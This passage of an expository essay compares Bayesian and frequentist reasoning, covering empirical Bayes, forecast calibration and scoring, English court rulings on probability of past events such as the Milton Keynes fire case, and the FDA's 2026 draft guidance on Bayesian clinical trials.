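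Suppose that each customer has a personal average number of claims per year, λ, and that the probability of x claims in a year is e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!, the usual formula for rare events. The averages vary among customers in some unknown way, which is the prior. Multiplying the probability of x claims by λ gives x + 1 times the probability of x + 1 claims. The average λ among customers who made x claims is therefore

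(x + 1) × P(x + 1 claims) / P(x claims),

where both probabilities refer to all customers together, so the insurer can estimate them by counting. A customer with no claims should average 1 × 1,317/7,840, or about 0.17 a year, and a customer with one claim 2 × 239/1,317, or about 0.36.

Robbins's method requires the same kind of problem to recur many times, with each parameter λ drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. He didn't think that rules for choosing a prior, such as Jeffreys's, solved the difficulty of not knowing that distribution.

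A related idea applies even when the unknown values do not come from a chance process. Robbins introduced it in 1950 as compound decision theory, which concerns a sequence of independent decision problems (Zhang, 2003, *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*). Suppose there are 1,000 unknown constants, each either −1 or 1, and one reading of each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Guessing 1 whenever the reading is positive, and −1 otherwise, is wrong about 159 times. But the average of all the readings can be used to estimate how many of the constants are 1. If the average is 0.8, about 900 of them are, and the best rule is to guess 1 whenever the reading is above −1.1, which is wrong only about 70 times.

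The better rule makes fewer errors in total, but among the 100 constants that equal −1 it is wrong about 54% of the time, compared with 16% for the obvious rule. If you have reason to think a particular constant differs from the rest, the lower total is no guarantee for that constant.

*Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making* (Neyman, 1962) is named for two of Robbins's ideas. Neyman had little difficulty treating the number of galaxies in a group as random. But he also discussed a program that tested large numbers of chemicals on animals for signs that they might cure cancer, and thought that treating each chemical's effect as random would require "some violence against common sense". Later statisticians have used empirical Bayes most freely in cases of this kind. *Robbins, empirical Bayes and microarrays* (Efron, 2003) applied it to microarrays, which measure the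 activity of thousands of genes at once. With so many genes, statisticians can estimate from the data what share of them are unaffected.

### Scoring a forecaster

When no natural group of similar claims exists, one can group claims by the probability a person gave them, even if they have nothing else in common. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announce a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for the other percentages. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), points out that calibration resembles the frequency definition of probability but does not require repeated trials under constant conditions.

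Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts good. Suppose that it rains on three of the first five days of a ten-day period and on none of the last five. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | Chance of rain, first five days | Chance of rain, last five days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
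|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.21 |
| B | 60% | 0% | Yes | 0.12 |
| C | 90% | 10% | No | 0.17 |

Forecaster B's first five days contribute 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 1.2 and the last five contribute nothing, so the average over the ten days is 0.12. Forecaster A is calibrated but only repeats the general rate of rain. Forecaster C is too confident but can tell wet days from dry ones, and scores better than A. A commenter on *Frequentist vs Bayesian breakdown*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that the real difference between the two schools is that frequentists want their beliefs to match frequencies, while Bayesians want theirs to be close to the truth and will accept somewhat worse calibration to get there.

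Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of rain each evening, learns the result the next day, and always obeys the probability rules and conditionalizes. Dawid proved that this forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Whatever has happened so far, the expected difference between the next day's result and the forecast for it is zero by the forecaster's own probabilities, so the forecaster expects the differences to average out. The same is true for any selection of days, such as those that follow rain, if whoever selects them decides whether to include each day before knowing its weather.

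This certainty is a problem because real forecasters are often badly calibrated. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that the maximum exceeds it on 80 of 100 days. By her own probabilities, the chance of this was less than one in a billion. Most people would start naming higher temperatures. But she had already taken the whole record into account each evening, so raising her latest figure because of that record would break the rules of probability. Dawid concluded that people should change or discard their probabilities when these clash with events, as they would a computer program for medical diagnosis, even though doing so is incoherent.

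Joseph Kadane replied in the same journal that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Kadane added that no finite record can contradict a belief about the infinite future, and that nobody could write down in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery about the weather. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that the result also depends on feedback. People who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

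Oakes (1985) proved that no prior is calibrated whatever happens. For example, if it rains on exactly the days when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, the forecasts are miscalibrated, because rain follows every low forecast and no high one. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster who picks numbers at random can become calibrated on any sequence without knowing anything about the weather, as long as the weather cannot depend on the number picked. Frequentists therefore need to ask for more than calibration.

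### Forecasting political events

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its probability of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tell this story because many analysts still avoid numerical probabilities, arguing that world politics is too complex for them to mean much.

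Friedman and colleagues tested whether finer probabilities carry information or only noise, using data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The agency asked, for example, who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The data contain 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, made on average 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues calculated the Brier scores, then imitated vague language by dividing the probability scale into a few equal ranges and rounding each forecast to the middle of its range. With three ranges, corresponding to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, a forecast of 98% becomes 83%. If the finer numbers were only noise, rounding would not make the scores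 worse.

| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Increase with seven ranges | With three | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters were the best 2% of each year's participants. Rounding increased their errors by such large percentages partly because the original errors were tiny. For an event that happened, moving a forecast from 98% to 83% multiplies the error many times. Even so, rounding made the superforecasters' scores worse in every part of the scale, and they could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability on average. Other forecasters were too confident at the extremes, and rounding slightly improved the median score for their forecasts below 14% or above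 86%. Once Friedman and colleagues took forecasting skill into account, education and skill with numbers did not predict who benefited from precision, but an hour of training in probability did.

The comparison is limited because nobody forecast in words and the participants were volunteers. All the questions were about future events and could be settled within months. The project did not ask about past or present facts, such as whether a terrorist was hiding in a certain house.

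The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal had asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance other than greater conviction, and the results answer his question. Suppose that one person says 70% and another says 60% about each of a long list of events, 70% of which happen. The first person's Brier score will be lower by 0.01 on average, but a single question cannot reveal this difference. Luck makes the gap vary so much from question to question that it takes about 340 questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

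A good record is evidence about the forecaster. It gives other people a reason to take the forecaster's next 70% seriously, just as a thermometer's past accuracy gives us a reason to trust its next reading. But two forecasters with equally good records can give 60% and 80% for the same election, and the result won't show which was right. A good record in one field may also not carry over to another. Someone who predicts elections well may be poor at judging what causes fires, and deciding which past forecasts are relevant is the reference class problem again. For many fires, nobody ever learns the cause, so those judgments can't be scored.

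### When Bayesian intervals capture the truth

A frequentist can check how often a Bayesian's intervals contain the true value without deciding what a posterior means. Suppose a Bayesian estimates an unknown constant from readings, each with a standard error of 1, using a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the true value is 3, the 95% interval from a single reading contains it in only 41% of repetitions, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. With 100 readings, the interval contains it in 94% of repetitions.

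Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises independently proved the general result that the posterior approaches a bell curve that doesn't depend on the prior as the number of independent observations grows. In its modern form, the theorem implies that this curve is centred close to the estimate a frequentist would use and is as wide as that estimate's sampling error, so 95% Bayesian intervals also have about 95% coverage.

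For Bayesian and frequentist answers to agree as the data grow, the statistical model must be right, the number of unknown parameters must stay fixed, and the true value must not lie at the edge of its possible range. The prior must also spread smoothly over values around the truth. A prior that gives an exact null hypothesis its own probability violates this last condition, which is why Bayesians and frequentists can still disagree about a null after 10,000 observations. When the conditions hold, agreement can come quickly. Berger describes a 1966 result by John Hartigan for intervals that leave out equal probability at each end. With n observations, their coverage differs from the stated probability by an amount proportional to 1/n, for nearly any prior that excludes no possible value.

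Neyman respected the theorem because it provided new information, unlike arguments that merely authorize people to use some prior. He objected that it seldom helps in practice, since an astronomer may have only one observation of a galaxy and a doctor only one blood sample. The theorem also concerns quantities that a statistician estimates from many similar observations, so it doesn't cover the cause of a fire.

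### Wald's theorem on decision rules

The mathematician Abraham Wald found a different connection in the 1940s. Any rule for making decisions from data has an average loss for each possible truth. The rule is inadmissible if another rule's average loss is never higher, whatever the truth is, and is lower in at least one case. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for someone with some prior.

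A test that announces "type A" when at least 7 of 12 balls are red is wrong for about 4% of type B urns and 12% of type A urns. A rule that uses only the first ball, and announces A if it is red, is wrong 30% of the time with either type, so it is inadmissible and no prior justifies it. The 7-ball rule is best for anyone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad and has a prior probability for type A between about 0.16 and 0.5. Neyman and Pearson's tests between two exact hypotheses all correspond to priors in this way.

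If wrongly announcing A is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the same rule suits someone whose prior for A is between about 0.65 and 0.91. The rule depends only on a combination of the prior and how bad each mistake is, so frequentists who use it need not hold any such prior. They can regard the weights as a statement about which mistakes matter more.

Wald's result holds in its simplest form when there are finitely many possible truths. When the range of possible truths is unlimited, some admissible rules correspond only to improper priors or to limits of Bayesian rules. Admissibility is also a low standard. Always announcing "type A" without looking at the balls is admissible, because no other rule is always right about type A urns.

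Jacob Steinhardt argues in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that knowing a better Bayesian rule exists is no use to someone who doesn't know which one it is. He prefers guarantees that hold whatever happens. In his example, a bettor can see many other people's bets before each horse race. The bettor treats these people as advisers and spreads money among them, shifting it towards those who have done well so far. If at most one dollar is at stake in each race, then after 10,000 races the bettor will have done worse than the best of a billion advisers by no more than about three cents a race on average. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the horses, but if every adviser is bad, the bettor will do badly too.

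One reply, apparently by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a frequentist method that works should have a Bayesian explanation. Sometimes it does. When forecasters lose points according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, Steinhardt's kind of strategy is ordinary Bayesian updating, with the advisers as the hypotheses. Under other penalties, the strategy differs from Bayesian updating. Even in the logarithmic case, an adviser's weight measures past success relative to the other advisers, and nobody has to believe that any of them is right.

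### Positions in between

Berger thinks that much of the quarrel comes from different meanings of "frequentist", and distinguishes four:

- Empirical frequentists want the accuracy that people report to match the accuracy they achieve over many different real problems.
- Procedural frequentists study imaginary repetitions of one problem.
- Computational frequentists ask only that a method use some average over possible data. Berger thinks that this has no force as a principle.
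- Conditional frequentists calculate error rates among data sets that are as informative as the one observed.

Berger argues that even Bayesians should accept the empirical principle, which was Neyman's own motivation, that a method's reported confidence should match how often it is right in repeated use. If a program reports 90% confidence on average but its intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time, something is wrong with it, even if its user honestly holds the prior. Frequentists, in turn, have to concede that they can't know how often rejected null hypotheses are true without knowing what share of the tested ones were true to begin with. In an example with four observations per test and half the null hypotheses true, reporting p-values as error probabilities can understate the real error rate about twentyfold. When the share is unknown, Berger suggests 1/2 as a default, but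 admits that this is "not completely compelling".

In 1984 the American statistician Donald Rubin proposed that statisticians use Bayes' theorem to draw conclusions from a model and frequency calculations to find out whether the model is any good, an approach others have called calibrated Bayes. One check is to simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look unusual beside them. For example, someone who thinks that order doesn't matter might watch 1,000 tosses from the device that strictly alternates heads and tails. Their fitted model predicts about 500 switches between heads and tails, give or take about 16, but the device produces 999. Rubin's approach accepts that a prior and model can fail a test, unlike a purely personal degree of belief.

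In a 2013 paper on the philosophy of Bayesian statistics, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that Bayesian practice at its best resembles Popper's account of science, in which people propose a model, derive its consequences and try to refute it. A prior is one more assumption to test. They reject the idea that science advances by raising the posterior probability of true theories, because the models statisticians use are nearly always false and known to be false. This is a large concession, since it limits Bayes' theorem to inference within a model and gives it no role in deciding whether a hypothesis like general relativity is true. Testing models this way also does little for a single fixed claim, for which there may be no further data to check against.

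On LessWrong, Andrew Critch argues in *Frequentist vs Bayesian breakdown* that people confuse three questions, namely whether degrees of belief should obey the probability rules, whether every probability is a degree of belief, and which method to use on a given project. Critch answers yes to the first, regards the second as a matter of wording, and says the third depends on the project. Someone can therefore give a house fire a probability of 0.7 and still use a confidence interval at work. *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on the same site, ends with a joint statement that frequentism usefully describes the performance of methods people can actually run, while Bayesianism strictly applies only with unlimited computation. The defender of Bayesian ideas agreed, but still wanted a theory that also tells people which methods to use. The two participants did not settle how important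 it is to have beliefs that no probability can express.

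## Courts and drug regulators

Courts and drug regulators regularly rule on questions with fixed answers, such as what caused a fire or whether a drug works. England's Court of Appeal has told judges not to put percentages on past events. The FDA accepts trials whose main result is the probability that a drug works, and its draft guidance of January 2026 explains how companies should calculate that probability.

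### The fire at Milton Keynes

*Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a fire at the council's recycling centre on 2 April 2005. Michael Nulty, an electrical engineer, had been repairing a control panel and was the only person working in the building. He said that he had gone to the canteen for tea and a cigarette, and would never have smoked in the processing area, where waste covered the floor. The council sued him, alleging that he had dropped a cigarette end there. He died before the trial. His insurer blamed an old electric cable that workers had left behind when they removed a machine in 1996. Nobody had realized that the cable was still live.

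The trial judge considered three causes: a cigarette end, a spark from the cable and arson by an intruder. He ruled out the intruder. The most likely account of a spark required a rat to gnaw through very hard insulation and somebody to push the damaged part against metal while the power was off. The spark then had to start a smouldering fire when the power came back, and the cable had to stay live for another half an hour. The judge called this a remote possibility. He also thought it unlikely that an experienced electrician, who had once been a part-time fireman, would smoke among waste paper. But he thought a spark from the cable was far less likely, so he held that the cigarette was legally the probable cause.

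We can restate this reasoning as Bayes' theorem, with invented figures. Suppose that someone who knew the site and the people gave a probability of 0.02 to Nulty starting a fire with a cigarette that afternoon and 0.002 to the cable starting one, and that nothing else could start one. A fire is certain if either of these happens and impossible otherwise, so once the alarm sounds, the probability of the cigarette is

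0.02 / (0.02 + 0.002) ≈ 0.91.

Before the fire, the cigarette was ten times as probable a cause as the cable, and it still is. The fire only ruled out the possibility, which had probability 0.978, that there would be no fire that afternoon. A cause can therefore be unlikely before a fire and still be the probable cause once the fire has happened.

The insurer appealed. The council's lawyer argued that a cause is proved if its probability is above 50%, and that a court with a closed list of causes should assign a probability to each. Lord Justice Toulson called this "intrinsically unsound". He accepted percentages for future events and for the average effect of smoking on lung cancer, but not a 25% chance that something has already happened: "Either it has or it has not." This is Neyman's argument that a fixed claim has probability 0 or 1, here applied to the cause of a fire. Toulson said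 a judge should ask whether the case for believing in the suggested cause is stronger than the case for not believing in it.

The Court of Appeal nevertheless dismissed the insurer's appeal. Toulson agreed that the spark explanation needed "a remarkable combination of unlikely events", while the only objection to the cigarette explanation was that Nulty would not have been expected to behave that way. He was still comparing how improbable the two causes were, without using numbers.

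### Causes that nobody listed

Toulson did find one mistake in the trial judge's reasoning. The judge had written as if the law automatically made the least unlikely suspected cause the probable one. Toulson held that there is no such rule, relying on a 1985 decision about the ship *Popi M* by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

A ship sank in calm seas and fair weather after water poured into its engine room through a hole. Its owners blamed a collision with a submarine, and their insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine collision highly improbable, but he accepted it because he had rejected the insurers' detailed account of how wear and tear had done the damage. In the House of Lords, Lord Brandon compared this reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's rule that when you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. He said the rule works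 only when all the relevant facts are known, and here the ship lay too deep for a diver to inspect the hole. He added that a judge can always find that the party with the burden of proof has failed to prove its case.

A Bayesian can agree with this decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability of a submarine sinking the ship on that voyage was one in a million, and that of wear and tear sinking it in some way nobody had described was one in 100,000. Given that the ship sank, the probability that a submarine sank it is then only about 0.09. In the Nulty case, the probability that the cigarette started the fire falls below one half if causes nobody listed had a combined probability above 0.018 of starting one that afternoon. Judges can't easily put a number on such causes, but they can consider how much evidence is missing, as Toulson told them to do.

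Brandon also argued that it offends common sense to find that an extremely improbable event probably happened. This is right if the event is still improbable after the judge has considered all the evidence, including the sinking, but wrong if "improbable" means improbable beforehand, as the cigarette example shows.

The American legal scholar Michael Pardo imagines a jury that gives the plaintiff's story a probability of 0.4 and the defendant's 0.2. If the burden of proof requires a probability above 0.5, the plaintiff loses, although the plaintiff's story is twice as probable. Pardo objects that this makes the plaintiff bear the whole risk of the unknown 0.4. The *Popi M* decision implies that an English judge should accept this result.

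### Responses to the ruling

David Spiegelhalter criticized the ruling in *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*, a post on the Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty. The Duchess of Cambridge was pregnant at the time, and he pointed out that by the court's reasoning nobody could give a probability that her baby was a girl, because the baby's sex was already settled. He added that he would have to tell his postgraduate students that the court had declared the philosophy behind their course in Bayesian statistics illegal.

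Some readers defended the court. One traced Toulson's remark to *Hotson*, a 1987 case about a hospital that was slow to diagnose a boy's hip injury. The trial judge had awarded a quarter of the damages because prompt treatment would have given the boy a 25% chance of avoiding a disability. The House of Lords held that he should receive nothing, because the fall had probably made the disability inevitable. Once a court decides that something probably happened, the law treats it as certain. On this reading, Toulson was describing what a court does after reaching its decision, which is consistent with a Bayesian account of how to reach it. But he made the remark while rejecting a way of reaching the decision, so the defence doesn't fully succeed.

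Ian Hunt, a statistician, and Nicholas Mostyn, then a High Court judge, replied at length in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (2019). They use the example of a covered coin, as Spiegelhalter has done, and interpret the probability of a past event as a degree of belief. They therefore see nothing false or, in Toulson's word, "pseudo-mathematical" about stating such a probability.

They also show that the numbers can prevent a mistake. In a 2014 case, Mostyn had to decide whether a mother had deliberately turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen. A student nurse might have done it by accident, or the oxygen might never have been off. To illustrate his reasoning, he supposed a probability of 0.55 that somebody had turned it off and, if so, 0.6 that it was the nurse and 0.4 that it was the mother. The probabilities are then:

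| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody turned the oxygen off | 0.45 |
| The nurse turned it off by accident | 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 |
| The mother turned it off deliberately | 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 |

The local authority's lawyer wanted Mostyn to decide first whether the oxygen had been off. Mostyn would have found that it had, treated this as certain, and then found the nurse responsible, although the probability of the nurse being responsible was only 0.33. He concluded that judges should weigh all the possibilities together. A commenter on Spiegelhalter's post raised a similar problem with the Nulty trial, where the judge had ruled out an intruder and any other smoker before he compared Nulty's cigarette with the cable. If an intruder and another smoker had a combined prior of 0.01 in the invented example, the probability for Nulty's cigarette would be 0.625 instead of 0.91.

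Later courts have followed Toulson. In 2017 Mr Justice Francis considered the death of a ten-year-old girl by strangulation. He put the probability of suicide at about 10%, an accident at about 45%, and an act by a family member at about 45%. Because the probabilities of the two innocent explanations added up to more than 50%, he held that the local authority had not proved its case. In 2018 the Court of Appeal ruled, in *Re A*, that his approach was wrong. It quoted Toulson with approval and told judges to decide on an overall assessment of the evidence, not by reference to percentages. Hunt and Mostyn complain that judges may now reason with probabilities in private but can't say so in their judgments. They admit to an element of self-vindication, since the ruling also cast doubt on Mostyn's own method. They don't claim that judges must use Bayes' theorem. Francis himself warned against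 treating his figures as measurements, and it would be hard to defend them as such. But his argument requires only that the three probabilities add up to 1 and that an accident and suicide together are at least as probable as a killing.

### Bayes' theorem before juries

Criminal courts have been wary of Bayes' theorem for a different reason. In *Regina v Adams*, decided in April 1996, Denis Adams appealed against his conviction for rape. According to the Open University's summary, a prosecution expert put the chance of a random man matching the DNA at 1 in 200 million, and no other evidence linked Adams to the crime. The victim had described a man aged 20 to 25 and did not pick Adams out of a line-up. Adams was 37 and had an alibi. The defence's expert invited jurors to give every piece of evidence a number and combine the numbers using Bayes' theorem.

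Invented figures show why a defendant might want jurors to use Bayes' theorem. Suppose that, before any evidence about Adams, the odds on his guilt were 1 to 200,000, because many other men could have committed the crime. A DNA match with a 1 in 200 million chance of occurring at random raises the odds to 1,000 to 1. If the alibi and the failed identification together are 40 times as probable if he is innocent, the odds fall to 25 to 1, or a probability of about 0.96. If the true chance of a random match were 1 in 2 million, the final probability would be only 0.2. A juror who hears "1 in 200 million" may give no weight to the alibi.

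The court allowed the appeal, but said that Bayes' theorem "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". According to Times Higher Education, it held that jurors don't decide by using a formula. A second jury convicted Adams, and in October 1997 the court repeated that such theorems only distract jurors from their task in straightforward cases, according to a solicitors' association's note of the decision (LCCSA, *R v Denis Adams (No.2)*, 1997). The judges were worried about what jurors could manage, so their objection would stand even if everyone agreed that guilt has a probability.

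In July 1996, in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which involved a different man called Adams, the same court suggested wording that makes the calculation easy by expressing it as a count of men. The judge tells the jury that only about four or five men in the area could have left the stain and that the defendant is one of them. The jury must then decide, on all the evidence, whether it is sure that he left it. If nothing else distinguished these men, the probability that the defendant left the stain would be 1/4 or 1/5, which is what Bayes' theorem gives when all the men in the area are equally likely beforehand to have left it.

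### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA had agreed with the drug industry to publish guidance on Bayesian trials, and it announced a draft on 12 January 2026. The recommendations in the draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), are not binding.

In an ordinary trial, the company has to keep the Type I error rate, the chance of declaring success for a drug that does nothing, at or below 2.5%. In a Bayesian trial, success usually means that the probability of a large enough benefit exceeds some threshold:

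P(d > a) > c.

Here d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The FDA accepts several ways of choosing a and c.

A company can set a to zero and choose c to keep the Type I error rate at 2.5%, which holds the probability to the same standard that Neyman applied to a test. With a flat prior and a single analysis at the end, c = 0.975 achieves that rate in simple cases. If the company plans to look at the data several times, it must use stricter thresholds, which it usually finds by simulating thousands of trials. The FDA considers choosing c this way suitable when the Bayesian analysis serves mainly to allow a flexible design, or when the prior contains no outside information.

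The company can instead treat the posterior as the probability that the drug works. If it is 0.98, there is a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work, and the question is whether that risk is acceptable. This requires a prior that accurately summarizes what was known before the trial. The probability required for approval can also depend on the drug's risks, the seriousness of the disease and the harm of approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one.

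When the FDA and the company agree not to control the Type I error rate, the FDA asks for other calculations, such as the share of successful simulated trials in which the drug really worked. The company simulates these trials using a range of plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, not only the prior it will use in the analysis. This shows how often the trial would mislead people if the company's prior were wrong.

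The FDA asks most about priors that borrow data from earlier trials. A company should fix its prior before the trial, consider all the relevant evidence, including unfavourable studies, and explain any omissions. It should say roughly how many patients' worth of data the prior adds, and report how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. Borrowed data usually have to count for less than new data. For example, if a company tested a drug in children and counted all its adult patients in full, the adult results could meet the threshold before any child had taken the drug. One remedy is a mixture prior, which combines the old results with a vague prior, so that the old results lose influence if the new ones conflict with them.

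Borrowing earlier data makes the Type I error rate harder to interpret. Suppose an earlier trial, half the size of the new one, found a benefit 1.4 standard errors above zero, and the prior counts its patients in full. With a success threshold of c = 0.975, a useless drug would then pass the new trial about 8% of the time instead of 2.5%. Some statisticians have used this increase to measure how much a prior influences the result. The FDA advises against doing so, because the calculation assumes that the drug has no effect while the prior makes an effect probable. A sceptic can reply that the prior may be wrong, and that a false alarm does harm when it is. The FDA partly accepts this, since it still wants simulations of what happens when the drug has no effect.

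Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, tells companies that they may use Bayesian methods but will have to justify their priors and thresholds in detail. Several commenters thought the FDA was asking for too much. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that the drug industry lobby group PhRMA feared the paperwork would discourage companies from using even priors that contain no outside information. The biotechnology industry group BIO objected to treating Bayesian methods as a special tool for rare diseases and children. The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted more caution about children, since adult data may apply to a teenager but not to a small child.

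BIO also asked when companies must control the Type I error rate. The American Association for Cancer Research asked a similar question in its comment (AACR 2026), and also asked when a posterior probability can be taken at face value. The draft guidance gives examples but no firm rule. The newsletter Clinical Leader still called it a draft in June (*FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods*, 2026), and the FDA appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

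### A trial that borrowed from an earlier one

The FDA had already approved a product based on a Bayesian analysis. Rebyota is an enema made from donated stool. It restores gut bacteria in people who have had repeated infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. The company had planned two large placebo-controlled trials, but few patients wanted to risk getting a placebo when they could already get unapproved stool transplants. The FDA suggested that the company run one trial and formally borrow data from a smaller earlier one.

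Khanna, Assi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3*, report the results. Treatment succeeded if the diarrhoea did not return within eight weeks:

| | Success with Rebyota | Success with placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial | 25 of 39 (64%) | 19 of 43 (44%) | 20 points |
| New trial | 126 of 177 (71%) | 53 of 85 (62%) | 9 points |
| Bayesian estimate for the new trial | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 points |

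The Bayesian estimate gave a probability of 0.991 that Rebyota was better than placebo, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 2 to 24 points. The new trial's counts alone, with a flat prior, give a probability of about 0.92, which would not have been enough, so the conclusion depended on the 82 borrowed patients. The model gave those patients less than full weight. Merging the two trials, which counts them in full, gives a probability of about 0.995.

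The company and the FDA had agreed that a probability above about 0.975 would count as one successful trial, and that a probability above about 0.999 would be persuasive enough to replace two. They had chosen these thresholds to give the usual Type I error rates if the analysis borrowed no outside data. Rebyota's result fell between the two, according to the FDA's briefing document (2022). The FDA approved it later that year.

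The two trials had defined their patient groups differently. In its review after the new trial, the FDA recommended applying that trial's definitions to the data borrowed from the earlier one. This raised the probability from 0.986 to 0.991. Both figures pass the same threshold, but the change could have mattered if the result had been close.

### What judges and regulators each object to

Toulson's objection applies to Rebyota too. Either it prevents more relapses than a placebo or it doesn't, yet the FDA published a probability of 0.991 that it does, without discussing what such a number could mean. The agency's questions were about which patients' data the company had borrowed for the prior, how similar those patients were to the ones in the trial, and how much the borrowed data influenced the result.

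English judges object to expressing probability as a number but are fairly relaxed about priors. They are expected to consider an event's "inherent probability", meaning how likely it was before the particular evidence, and they usually judge this from experience. Hunt and Mostyn suggest basing it on how often such events happen, which raises the reference class problem. They borrow an example from Keynes, in which a postmaster could use the records of all customers to estimate the chance that Keynes would post a letter without a stamp, but Keynes could learn very little about his own habits from those records. A judge who has heard days of evidence about one person is closer to Keynes's position than to the postmaster's.

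The difference in attitude is probably partly due to incentives. A company profits if its prior favours its drug, so the FDA has good reason to ask where the prior came from, and the FDA can settle the question before the trial begins. A judge has no such stake, and hears evidence about what usually happens along with evidence about what happened in the case. The FDA can also simulate thousands of trials of a useless drug and count how many succeed, which nobody can do for the fire at Milton Keynes.
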